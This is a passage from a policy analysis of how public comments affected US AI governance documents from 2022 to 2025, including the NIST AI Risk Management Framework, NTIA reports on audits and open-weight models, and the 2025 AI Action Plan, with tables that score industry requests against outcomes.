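| Unnamed | "Creating a trustworthy AI requires balancing each of these characteristics" | "Creating trustworthy AI requires balancing each of these characteristics" |
| Unnamed | A developer "can have a different risk perspective than an AI deployer" | A developer "can have a different risk perspective than an AI actor" who deploys the model |

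These matches are the best evidence in the record that comments changed the framework, because the phrases are long and distinctive and first appeared in the framework after the comment period. Even so, someone else may have proposed the same wording first.

NIST also edited the wording it took from commenters. It removed the word "industry" from ITI's phrase about consensus, so the statement referred to experts in general. It declined to say that AI can "fix" unfair outcomes and said only that AI can "mitigate and manage" them. Counting these passages as simple victories for the commenters would miss the changes in meaning.

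### Developers, deployers and users

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it, often in its own product. A bank or hospital may deploy a model that another company built, so developers and deployers both want to know who has to manage the risks.

The first draft said little about shared responsibility for managing risk. The Chamber asked NIST to make clear that developers, deployers and users share it. NIST did so in the second draft, which made it the "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether AI was the right tool for a task and how to use it responsibly.

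The Chamber also asked NIST to say that a customer who turned a general-purpose tool into a system for a high-risk use had to comply with any requirements for high-risk systems, which would have weakened shared responsibility. ITI made a milder version of this argument about the second draft, writing that NIST's definitions overstated developers' control over general-purpose systems, since deployers largely decide how to use them.

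NIST accepted the factual point. Version 1.0 acknowledges that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used". But NIST did not accept the Chamber's conclusion. It wrote that all parties should manage risk in the systems they "develop, deploy, or use".

The unnamed commenter's edits show the same pattern. The commenter proposed two sentences about companies that release pre-trained models that other companies can adapt. The first was that developers and deployers can see risk differently, and the second was that the deployer is responsible for creating a trustworthy system for its own use.

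NIST adopted the first sentence almost word for word. It replaced the second with a statement that all those involved "share responsibilities for designing, developing, and deploying a trustworthy AI system". It also warned that deployers may not realise that their uses carry risks the developer did not foresee. A study that looked only for copied text would count this as a success for the commenter, even though NIST rejected the sentence with more practical effect.

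NIST made two additions about intellectual property in version 1.0. The Chamber had asked NIST to consider privacy, security and intellectual property when encouraging companies to share details of their algorithms. In one of the additions, NIST wrote that efforts to improve transparency should take account of "the need to safeguard proprietary information", a qualification that was in neither draft.

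The other addition could burden AI developers. NIST noted that training data may be under copyright and told organisations to address the risk of infringing other people's rights. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, had commented on both drafts. It may well have requested this addition, but the list of commenters does not show what it asked for. "Industry" includes companies whose interests conflict with those of AI developers.

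### Catastrophic risk

The first draft did not mention catastrophic risk. It did acknowledge that some systems might pose unacceptable risks, which raised the question of whether anyone should build or deploy them "at all".

The second draft was more direct. NIST wrote that where severe harms were occurring or catastrophic risks were present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks could be sufficiently mitigated. This is some of the strongest language in the framework, though companies are not required to follow it.

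NIST kept the sentence in version 1.0 but edited it. It replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels" and applied the advice to imminent negative impacts only if they were "significant". It also replaced "mitigated" with "managed". The second draft's possible responses to a risk included transferring it to someone else or accepting it, so a company can "manage" a risk without reducing it. But NIST also changed "in some cases" to "in cases", which made the advice slightly firmer.

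ITI told NIST after both drafts that missing data should not justify halting the development or use of a technology. ITI was writing about unmeasured risks, so its statement does not directly contradict the sentence about catastrophic risk. NIST kept its advice to stop and did not adopt ITI's statement.

The Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Berkeley researchers commented on the first draft. The first two organisations work on severe risks from advanced AI, so non-industry comments plausibly led NIST to add the sentence. The lists of names cannot confirm this. A researcher would need to find the request in one of their letters and check whether any company had also made it.

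### Who should judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks?

The change to independent assessment looks most like a concession to industry. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map identifies a system's context and possible effects, Measure assesses the risks, and Manage deals with them. Each function contains short, numbered descriptions of what an organisation should achieve.

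In the first draft, one aim under the Map function was that the "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks". NIST added that "ideally" an "independent third party" should make this judgment, or else experts from outside the system's front-line development team. Those experts would also consult stakeholders and affected communities. This advice was only an ideal, and a company could follow it by using its own staff from another team.

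BSA, the software industry's association, sent NIST a chart that compared the draft with BSA's own framework line by line. Green meant that NIST's version of an item was comparable, yellow that it lacked detail and red that it was missing. BSA's framework already recommended separate layers of independent review. BSA quoted NIST's sentence about third parties in the chart without asking NIST to remove it, and recommended that NIST also highlight independent review under Govern because such review mattered throughout the development of an AI system.

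In its letter, by contrast, the Chamber asked NIST to state that companies may audit their own systems and that "auditing" does not necessarily mean "external audit". It argued that audits varied in quality because technical standards for them were still being developed. The Chamber was commenting on the framework's references to auditing in general and did not mention the sentence under Map.

In the second draft, NIST split the sentence in two. It kept the part about benefits under Map, but described only what an assessment should be based on. It dropped the statement that the benefits should outweigh the risks and the suggestion of who should decide. NIST moved the part about assessors to Measure, where it called for involving internal experts outside the front-line team "and/or independent assessors".

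NIST removed the phrase "third party" and the suggestion that someone independent should judge whether the system was worth the risk. But it made the text firmer in one respect by dropping the word "ideally" and calling for regular assessments instead of a single evaluation.

Version 1.0 removed the separate line on weighing benefits under Map. It kept the choice between internal experts and independent assessors under Measure, but called for consultation with outsiders only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Each organisation sets its own tolerance, so it can largely decide how much outside advice it needs. NIST did not add independent review to the part of Govern that BSA had named, which covers roles, training and executive responsibility.

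The letters do not support the simple account that industry persuaded NIST to drop third-party review, although comparing only the first and final texts might suggest it. BSA asked for more independent review and did not get it in Govern. The Chamber wanted room for internal audits, which the final text gives companies, but the first draft had already allowed internal experts.

Other edits brought the text closer to the Chamber's position. The second draft dropped "auditing" from the first draft's list of activities that an organisation's policies should cover. The second draft also said that organisations often check a deployed system through "ongoing audits or monitoring", which NIST changed to "ongoing testing or monitoring" in version 1.0. But NIST never added the statement about internal audits that the Chamber had requested.

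The edit may also have been part of an ordinary reorganisation. NIST expanded and rearranged both Map and Measure between the drafts, and advice about who should assess a system fits naturally under Measure. This explains the move better than it explains the removal of "third party". NIST gave no reason for the edit, so the available evidence shows only that the result suited the Chamber.

BSA had clearer success with another part of the same passage. It argued that the heading "Risks and harms" ignored the positive effects of AI, and proposed "Impacts on Individuals, Groups, and Society". The heading in the second draft referred to "Impacts to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, and society".

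### An edit that disappeared again

Comparing only the first and last versions can also hide influence. Avanade complained that the first draft's discussion of safety seemed to cover physical safety but not mental health. In the second draft, NIST wrote that AI systems should not "cause physical or psychological harm", which appeared to address the complaint.

The unnamed commenter then pointed out that NIST had presented this phrase as part of a definition from an international technical standard, which did not contain it. NIST deleted the phrase from version 1.0. Avanade's apparent success therefore lasted five months, and NIST may have reversed it only because the quotation was inaccurate. The final definition still covers danger to "health", which could include mental health, but does not mention psychological harm.

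The same commenter called a passage on bias "alarmist". Both drafts had warned that AI could spread bias at a speed and scale "far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" of people and institutions. The commenter doubted this, given humanity's long history of discrimination. NIST removed the comparison but kept a warning that AI can "increase the speed and scale of biases".

### How many requests succeeded?

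The table sorts 22 specific requests from four industry commenters by outcome in version 1.0. It leaves out broad appeals to align the framework with international standards and requests for things already in the draft, such as flexibility.

| Commenter | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Drop the three classes; state that unmeasured risk is not necessarily high; note the lack of agreed measurement methods; distinguish human-facing systems; consider uses beyond the intended one | Recognise that developers of general-purpose AI have less control | Add criteria for judging risk; add a fifth function for responding to incidents |
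| BSA | Refer to "impacts" instead of "risks and harms" | Give executives the final decision on high-risk systems | Add independent review to Govern; add clear paths for staff to escalate concerns |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | State that responsibility is shared; protect intellectual property | Confirm that audits can be internal; add guidance on retiring systems | Make users responsible for high-risk uses of general-purpose tools; rename "accuracy" as "predictive accuracy" |
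| Avanade | Separate security from resilience; drop the claim that trust and risk are inversely related | None | Cover psychological safety; rename "privacy-enhanced" |

NIST met ten of the requests, partly met four and did not meet eight. That gives an unweighted preference attainment score of 12 out of 22, or about 55%.

The score probably overstates how much industry gained. Most successful requests needed only a new sentence or a clearer term. Several unsuccessful ones would have changed how the framework worked, such as ITI's proposal for a separate "Respond" function. ITI made that proposal in response to the concept paper and both drafts, and admitted that it would alter the framework significantly. Shapiro found a similar pattern in binding rules, where agencies agreed to clarify language more readily than to change policy.

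Some of the unmet requests would also have made the guidance more demanding. BSA wanted more independent review and clearer ways for staff to raise concerns, and ITI wanted a more developed plan for handling incidents. Refusing these requests is not evidence that NIST resisted industry pressure for weaker guidance.

The sample is too small and one-sided to show whether industry did better than others. The two lists contain about 160 entries, but the table covers only four commenters, all of them businesses or groups that represent businesses. A comparison could start with the letters from the ACLU, CSET and the Berkeley researchers. If they won a similar share of their requests, the 55% would suggest that NIST was generally receptive rather than that business had a special advantage.

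NIST also appears to have listened to groups outside industry. After rights groups commented on the second draft, NIST described version 1.0 as "rights-preserving", a label it had not used in either draft. Like the advice on catastrophic risk, this change fits the interests of non-industry commenters, but only their letters could show whether they asked for it.

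## Did comments change federal policy on audits, generative AI and advanced models?

Companies got much of what they wanted from federal AI consultations between 2023 and 2025, but they lost the clearest dispute with civil society. Many companies asked to regulate themselves, but officials recommended mandatory independent evaluation of some high-risk AI systems. Many companies asked officials not to restrict open-weight models, and officials declined to restrict them, but many academics, advocacy groups and private citizens had made the same request.

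The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, ran two of the five consultations covered here. NIST ran two, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau ran one. The first consultation began six months before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for the other four. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

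| Subject | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and accountability (NTIA) | Request April 2023, report March 2024 | Advice that no general federal law has put into effect |
| Generative AI Profile, or AI 600-1 (NIST) | Draft April 2024, final version July 2024 | Voluntary guidance, still in use |
| Misuse of advanced models, or AI 800-1 (NIST) | First draft July 2024, second draft January 2025 | Still a draft in June 2025, when the Commerce Department reorganised the institute that wrote it |
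| Open-weight models (NTIA) | Request February 2024, report July 2024 | Advice to President Biden |
| Reporting by developers of the largest models (Commerce) | Proposal September 2024 | Unfinished when President Trump revoked the order behind it |

### Independent audits

In its first consultation, NTIA asked how government could hold the companies that build and use AI systems accountable. Imbue, an AI company that had itself commented, analyzed about 1,450 responses in *Where are the good policy ideas?* and attributed 1,262 of them to individuals, 76 to non-profits, 52 to companies, 31 to industry groups and 27 to academic groups.

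The organisations disagreed over whether the law should force companies to accept outside checks. Companies and industry groups generally preferred self-regulation. The payroll company ADP argued that formal requirements could slow innovation and quickly go out of date. Johnson & Johnson wanted a system that encouraged companies to find and fix errors instead of penalising them for what they found. Non-profits and academics put more weight on enforceable legal standards. The Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis warned that audits and certifications would not create meaningful trust without strong consumer and civil rights protections.

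Imbue supported this account with selected quotations and did not count how many commenters took each side. It also had its own view, that liability for harm would restrain companies more than an audit requirement would. But the split it describes matches what companies asked for elsewhere, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's request that NIST let companies audit themselves.

NTIA sided with the non-profits on the main question. Its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) recommended that agencies require outside evaluation or certification, "in some circumstances", for systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety. For some systems, this would happen both before release and regularly afterwards. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, said more bluntly that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency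 calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

Supporters of voluntary frameworks were unhappy with the result. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers", and argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a changing technology.

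Companies got more of what they wanted on the proposal's scope. NTIA limited mandatory evaluation to high-risk systems, and Davidson told reporters that the meaning of high risk would vary by sector (Axios, 2024). This resembles the "risk-based" regulation that 19 companies had endorsed by name. NTIA also proposed to build on NIST's risk management work, but this was not much of a concession to industry. Imbue found that commenters of every kind who mentioned the NIST framework or similar standards spoke well of them.

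NTIA was also cautious in its report about liability, which can cost companies more than an audit. Senator Richard Durbin, writing for the Senate Judiciary Committee, had told NTIA that an accountability system must include potential civil liability for harm caused by AI. NTIA recommended only that agencies work with interested parties on how existing liability rules apply and whether to supplement them.

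The audit recommendation is better evidence that companies failed to persuade NTIA than that non-profits succeeded. NTIA chose accountability as its subject before anyone commented, and its officials may have favoured mandatory checks from the start. NTIA also had more freedom than a regulator because it could recommend audits without having to impose them, pay for them or defend them in court. Companies that disliked the idea could still oppose it in Congress.

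Some industry leaders have since become more open to audits. Notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* appear to record OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that independent federal auditing "makes a lot of sense".

### Open-weight models

NTIA's second consultation was about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The executive order defined these as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding ways to attack computer networks.

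Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or see how people use them. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, according to a study cited in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But open weights also let hospitals or banks run a model without sending their data to another company.

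NTIA (2024) said in its request for comment that it would use the responses in a report to the president. NTIA counted 332 responses. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362, and Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, found 326 after removing duplicates. Of these, 241 came from individuals, 30 from companies and 9 from trade associations.

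#### A request from nearly everyone

Many commenters asked NTIA to consider only the *marginal risk* of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as search engines. For example, if a chatbot can explain how to commit a crime but the same instructions are already easy to find online, publishing the model's weights adds little to the risk of that crime.

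This test helps supporters of open models when evidence is scarce, because their opponents must show that open weights increase risk. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for it, but so did Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge and a group of academics led by Rishi Bommasani. NTIA adopted the test and added the condition that the risk must also exceed that of models whose weights are already public.

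The companies may have made no difference to this decision, because academics and advocacy groups made the same request to NTIA. Some of the reasoning also originated with academics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited the researcher Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues when it asked NTIA to consider marginal risk. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, later acknowledged that it had drawn on a Stanford policy brief in its comments on open models.

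The timing is another reason for doubt. Davidson said in a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. Officials can't have learned this from letters that arrived in the final week, though they could have learned it from earlier letters, meetings or published research.

The Chamber supported its request by quoting the NIST framework's statement that acceptable risk depends heavily on context. The Chamber had praised NIST's similar position on risk tolerance while NIST was drafting the framework. A trade association can therefore use a sentence from one agency's voluntary guidance to argue its case before another agency.

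#### Disagreement over restrictions

Commenters were more divided over what the government should do about open models. The table shows some of the positions that NTIA quoted.

| Commenter | Type | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Company | Allow open weights even for the most advanced models |
| GitHub | Company | Current evidence does not justify restrictions |
| OpenAI | Company | Open weights would have prevented it from cutting off state-backed hackers |
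| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | University centre | Do not impose export controls now, but prepare them |
| Anthony Barrett | Individual expert | Publish weights only after a staged release has revealed no substantial risks |

Other commenters took similar positions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) asked NTIA not to restrict open models and compared the issue to past disputes over encryption. MIRI (2024), a non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, focused its answers on the risk that people would lose control of powerful systems.

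NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring the risks, or accepting and promoting openness, and it chose to monitor. Officials wrote that there was not enough evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. They recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for action and keep the option of restricting some future models.

This outcome is closest to the Johns Hopkins position in the table. Databricks got the immediate result it wanted but not a commitment to leave the most advanced models alone. NTIA also recommended that the government or independent bodies audit some closed models, which companies that wanted less oversight had little reason to welcome. Part of its reasoning was that the abilities of closed models give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

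Commenters also gave NTIA conflicting estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. A longer gap would give officials more time to study a dangerous ability in closed models before it appeared in open ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated the gap at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open models, cited recent gaps of eight to ten months, while Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. NTIA did not choose between them and recommended that the government measure the gap itself.

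The main weakness of NTIA's approach is that evidence of danger may emerge only after a developer has released a dangerous model, when nobody can recall the weights. Officials acknowledged this risk but argued that a ban would make it harder for researchers to gather the evidence the government needed.

Civil society groups, among others, welcomed the report. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the report's broad approach. Public Knowledge highlighted its finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. NTIA wrote that it based its findings "in large part" on comments and public events, so the comments probably shaped the report, but they don't show that companies had more influence than anyone else.

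### NIST's Generative AI Profile

In the April 2024 draft of its Generative AI Profile, NIST listed risks such as false information and privacy violations, along with actions organisations could take against them. It marked many of these actions as "foundational", meaning they were part of the minimum an organisation should do.

SIIA (2024), which has nearly 400 member companies, objected that NIST had marked more than 315 actions this way. It argued that a company using a custom-built model internally doesn't face the same risks as one offering a chatbot to the public, and that small firms could struggle with the full list. It also asked NIST to:

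- link each risk to the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the original framework
- specify which actions were for developers and which for deployers
- present third-party audits as suggestions, since the methods were still developing
- reconsider its advice on tracing the origin of digital content, because the technology was immature

NIST made some of these changes in the final version that July. By its own count, it cut the list from more than 400 actions to just over 200. It dropped the "foundational" label, so audits became suggestions like all the other actions. It also named the relevant characteristics of trustworthy AI under each risk, but kept its separate list of risks. It did not divide the work between developers and deployers as clearly as SIIA wanted, and left organisations to decide which actions applied to them. Tracing the origin of content remained one of the profile's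 main subjects.

The removal of the "foundational" label matters most. A company that ignored a foundational action would have had to explain, perhaps to a customer or a court, why it had not done the minimum. Ignoring a suggestion is much easier to justify. Without a required minimum, the profile is also easier to comply with, and compliance gives companies a defence under laws such as the one in Texas.

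SIIA's letter plausibly contributed to these changes, but it is weak evidence that industry caused them. A list of more than 400 actions was unwieldy for everyone, and NIST could have shortened it without being asked. SIIA was also a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with NIST, so it could also have made its case there.

A better test would compare SIIA's requests with those of groups that wanted stricter guidance. Public Knowledge also commented on the draft, in its *NIST AI RMF Comments*. If it and similar groups asked NIST to keep the minimum set of actions, removing the set would be a win for industry over their objections. If they also found the list too long, hardly anyone would have opposed the change.

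### Guidance on the misuse of advanced models

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote AI 800-1 to help developers prevent people from using advanced models to cause serious harm. The first draft, released in July 2024, covered steps such as predicting a model's dangerous abilities, testing for them and protecting the model's weights from theft.

The institute's second draft, released in January 2025, was more accommodating and more detailed than the first. It put more emphasis on marginal risk and explained how the guidance applied to open models. It also added advice for other organisations in the supply chain, such as those that host models or build products with them. New appendices covered how to evaluate models and manage chemical, biological and cyber risks.

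The first two changes suited companies that publish open models, but the institute had reasons to make them that were unrelated to industry pressure. Academics and advocacy groups had already asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk, and NTIA had endorsed the idea in its own report. The advice for other organisations resembles SIIA's request that NIST separate the duties of developers from those of their customers, though SIIA made that request about the Generative AI Profile.

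The new appendices gave developers more to do, so they don't look like a concession to companies that wanted lighter guidance. They fit better with the concerns of groups such as the Johns Hopkins centre, which had told NTIA that no published study had measured how much a model trained on virus research would help someone develop a biological weapon.

The institute invited another round of comments until March 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. Any victories commenters won through changes in the second draft were in a voluntary document that was still unfinished.

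### A reporting rule for the largest models

The Commerce Department's proposal was the only one of the five that would have created binding duties. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. California later used the same 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

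The bureau wanted to know how companies protected their models and what they had found when testing them for dangerous abilities. It estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies. It asked for comments on the reporting schedule, the storage of sensitive information and the thresholds.

This proposal could have been the best test of influence among the five, because the bureau would have had to answer significant comments in a final rule. Researchers could then have compared the draft, the objections, the official replies and the final text. But President Trump revoked the executive order that set the policy behind the proposal before the bureau finished the rule.

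The election explains the rule's failure much better than the comments do, even though a simple score would count every opponent of the rule as completely successful. The comments could have decided the outcome only by delaying the rule. When the comment period ended in October 2024, the bureau had about three months to finish before the new president took office, and detailed objections may have made that harder. Even if the bureau had finished, the new administration could have moved to repeal the rule.

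### Did governments ignore citizens?

In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno argue that governments ask citizens about AI and then do little with the answers. They compared NTIA's consultation on open models with an Australian one on responsible AI and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap. Their evidence shows that the governments did too little to reach ordinary people, but it is much weaker on whether the governments ignored the people who did respond.

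Colombia's consultation had the most obvious problems. The ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, did not link to it in the announcement, and gave people just over a week to respond. Only 73 did, and 42 of them were academics. NTIA allowed about five weeks but asked 52 questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that it had publicised the request beyond official notices and speeches in Washington. Australia did more, with a two-month comment period, a series of roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people.

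The paper also criticises all three governments because less than 1% of their populations took part. That standard is unreasonable. In the United States, 1% would be more than three million people, and NTIA would have struggled to read all their answers to 52 questions.

Aaronson and Moreno sorted commenters by type and rated each government on a scale of public participation. They did not compare what citizens asked for with the resulting policies, which would be necessary to show that governments ignored citizens. The American part of their comparison relies on Aaronson's earlier study of NTIA, which she says focused more on the process than on the comments.

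Aaronson also makes a significant error in that earlier study, writing that NTIA left the details of the public's response out of its July 2024 report. NTIA quoted commenters at length in its endnotes, and one note on marginal risk cites 17 of them. *Lost in Translation* repeats the criticism more mildly, saying that NTIA did not show how the comments had influenced its report.

Aaronson's argument about private citizens is better supported. NTIA's notes mainly cite organisations and named experts, although individuals sent about three-quarters of the comments. Aaronson tried to ask NTIA staff why they had not summarised the public's views, but they cancelled the interview.

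Yet Aaronson found that most individuals who commented supported open-source AI, and NTIA declined to restrict it. This outcome doesn't prove that officials read their letters, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that their views were lost.

Those individuals did not represent the wider public either. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported making powerful AI models open source and 47% opposed it. An agency that follows its commenters can therefore go against public opinion, even when most of them are private citizens.

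The Australian evidence contradicts the paper's conclusion more directly. The government published an interim response that linked concerns in the submissions to specific measures. It set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards and promised to consider a permanent one, which Aaronson and Moreno describe as a response to public comments. They still rated Australia unresponsive because they thought the government had not really changed its policies.

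Colombia best fits Aaronson and Moreno's argument. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, and they found that it kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told them it had incorporated relevant contributions but did not identify any particular change.

The paper can't show whether companies fared better than citizens, because it does not compare their success. Its few examples of suggestions that the Australian government took up include ones from the American software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. It also gives conflicting figures for trade associations' share of the Australian submissions, 6.7% in a table and 14.3% in the text.

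## Did the 2025 AI Action Plan follow industry's requests?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 met many of the requests that technology companies had sent to the White House. But President Trump had set the plan's direction in an executive order before he asked for comments, so most of this agreement is weak evidence of influence. Companies also did not get several things they wanted, and the administration told NIST to rewrite parts of a framework that many companies had praised.

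### From the executive order to the plan

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy and called for a plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its request for information on 6 February. According to NITRD, the plan had to identify the actions needed to maintain that dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. OSTP was asking commenters how to pursue a policy the government had already chosen.

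The comment period closed on 15 March, a little over five weeks after it opened. (The press release *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* gives "a seven-week span", which is closer to the time between the executive order and the deadline.) Three days later the government had counted more than 8,700 comments but published none, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Early news coverage therefore relied on letters that companies and advocacy groups had published themselves.

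The White House released the 10,068 comments in April and the plan on 23 July. The plan advises federal agencies but has no legal force. On the same day, Trump issued three executive orders that bind agencies, covering "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI.

### How IAPP compared the comments with the plan

After the plan came out, IAPP compared it with the comments from 755 organisations, including companies, non-profits, universities, professional associations and state and local governments. Individuals had written more than 9,000 others. The organisations together therefore sent less than 8% of the comments, and companies and trade associations sent only some of those.

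IAPP sorted the plan's recommendations into those that matched a significant trend in the organisations' comments and those that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities. The first group included AI education, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The second included the campaign against "woke AI", which only a few organisations had made a priority, and financial pressure on states with strict AI laws. IAPP also listed common requests that were missing from the plan.

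IAPP's method is loose, since it did not explain how many comments made a trend or give counts for each topic. Some of its sorting also fits poorly with its own reporting from March. It listed the pressure on states among the administration's ideas, although it had earlier reported that companies wanted a national law to replace differing state rules. It also wrote that the administration went further than commenters by promising faster permits, but Anthropic had asked for permitting reform. The new elements were the methods, such as withholding money from states and cutting environmental rules. IAPP describes itself as policy neutral, but it had also filed a comment.

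Individuals and organisations differed most clearly on copyright. Nearly all the individuals worried that AI companies were infringing copyright when training their models, according to IAPP, while organisations were divided. The plan does not mention copyright, the subject on which individuals most agreed. Organised letter campaigns may explain part of that agreement.

### Seven requests and their results

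The table compares seven requests with the plan. Many of the positions come from American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a think tank's summary of prominent responses, and from IAPP's March article. The results are based on AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan in an archive of AI policy documents. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, and these seven requests cover only the best-known disputes.

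| Request | Who asked | Who opposed it or wanted something else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Business Roundtable | Electronic Frontier Foundation, National Conference of State Legislatures | Partly met |
| Keep standards voluntary | IBM, ServiceNow, Johnson & Johnson | Center for AI Policy, which wanted mandatory outside audits | Mostly met |
| Speed up permits and power for data centres | Anthropic, Google, Business Roundtable | No prominent opponent | Mostly met |
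| Support open-weight models | Meta, IBM | Anthropic, which wanted export limits on some weights | Met |
| Tighten controls on chip exports | Anthropic | SIIA, which warned against heavy-handed controls | Mostly met |
| Test advanced models for security risks | Anthropic (as a legal duty), OpenAI and Google (in partnership with government) | Center for AI Policy, which wanted mandatory outside audits | Met as a voluntary arrangement |
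| Protect the right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | News/Media Alliance, Alden Global Capital, Hollywood figures, most individuals | Unmet |

### Requests the administration already favoured

In the plan, the administration proposed no general requirement for AI developers to test or audit their models or disclose information about them. It wanted NIST to bring companies and researchers together to develop national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. This is close to what IBM and ServiceNow had requested. But Trump had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, which the plan describes as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". He would probably have avoided new mandates even without the companies' requests.

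In at least one case, the administration preferred enforcement to voluntary measures. It recommended that research institutions with federal funding get synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wanted to enforce this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Data centres are another case where the policy came first. According to the AI Action Plan, Trump had already reformed environmental review at almost every relevant agency and created a National Energy Dominance Council. The administration also proposed new exemptions from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act for data centre work that normally has little environmental effect. It wanted to make federal land available and extend FAST-41, a federal permitting process for large projects, to all eligible data centres. Business Roundtable had asked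 for shorter environmental reviews, and it later welcomed the plan's permitting measures in a statement collected by The American Presidency Project.

The administration did not adopt Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target. Adopting it would have been better evidence of influence than general support for more power, because few people would have chosen that number independently.

The result on state laws was more mixed. The administration told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit funding that the state's rules might make less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's powers. But the administration wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws".

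Companies had asked for federal preemption, which an advisory plan cannot impose. The White House had backed a ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill shortly before the plan appeared. The plan's funding condition therefore looks more like a fallback after that defeat than a response to the companies' comments. Companies could have influenced the White House's support for the ban, but the match between their letters and the plan does not show that they did.

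### Requests that divided the companies

Industry's most likely win on a contested issue was on open-weight models. The administration wrote that whether to publish a model's weights was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a "supportive environment" for open models. One of its reasons, that American open models could become global standards, resembles Meta's argument that open models support US leadership.

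The plan did not include Anthropic's proposed export limits on some model weights. The administration did respond to the company's related concern about theft by telling security agencies to help developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal staff.

Trump's goal of AI dominance did not settle the dispute over open weights, because both sides claimed to serve that goal. But the Biden administration had also declined to restrict open weights, so only the plan's active encouragement of them was new.

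On export controls, the plan partly matched the requests of companies with different views. The administration wanted new controls on components of chip-making equipment and closer monitoring of where advanced chips go, in line with Anthropic's request for stricter controls and fewer loopholes. It also proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, which was similar to OpenAI's proposal to promote "democratic AI" in allied countries while restricting China's access.

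It is less clear how much commenters cared about export controls. American Action Forum found that most commenters emphasised targeted controls, while IAPP thought the administration gave export controls more weight than the comments did. The two may have read different comments, since American Action Forum discussed a few well-known organisations. The government already restricted exports of major chip-making systems, so the new proposals extended an existing policy.

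OpenAI came closest to getting what it wanted on testing. The administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" for risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic got the government testing it had supported but not the legal duty it had proposed for developers. The Commerce Department had decided to keep the centre before the plan came out.

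CAISI has since put the partnership into practice. NIST (2026) reported in March that the centre had agreements letting it access models before and after release and try to break their safeguards. The White House finished a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models that August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so researchers could not compare it with anyone's requests.

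### What companies did not get

OpenAI and Google had asked the government to defend their use of copyrighted material as "fair use", a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Trump expressed sympathy for this view in his speech announcing the plan, but the administration left it out of the plan itself. The News/Media Alliance had argued that existing law was sound and that courts could settle the disputes, so the omission partly suited publishers. But it also let AI companies continue training while those cases went on.

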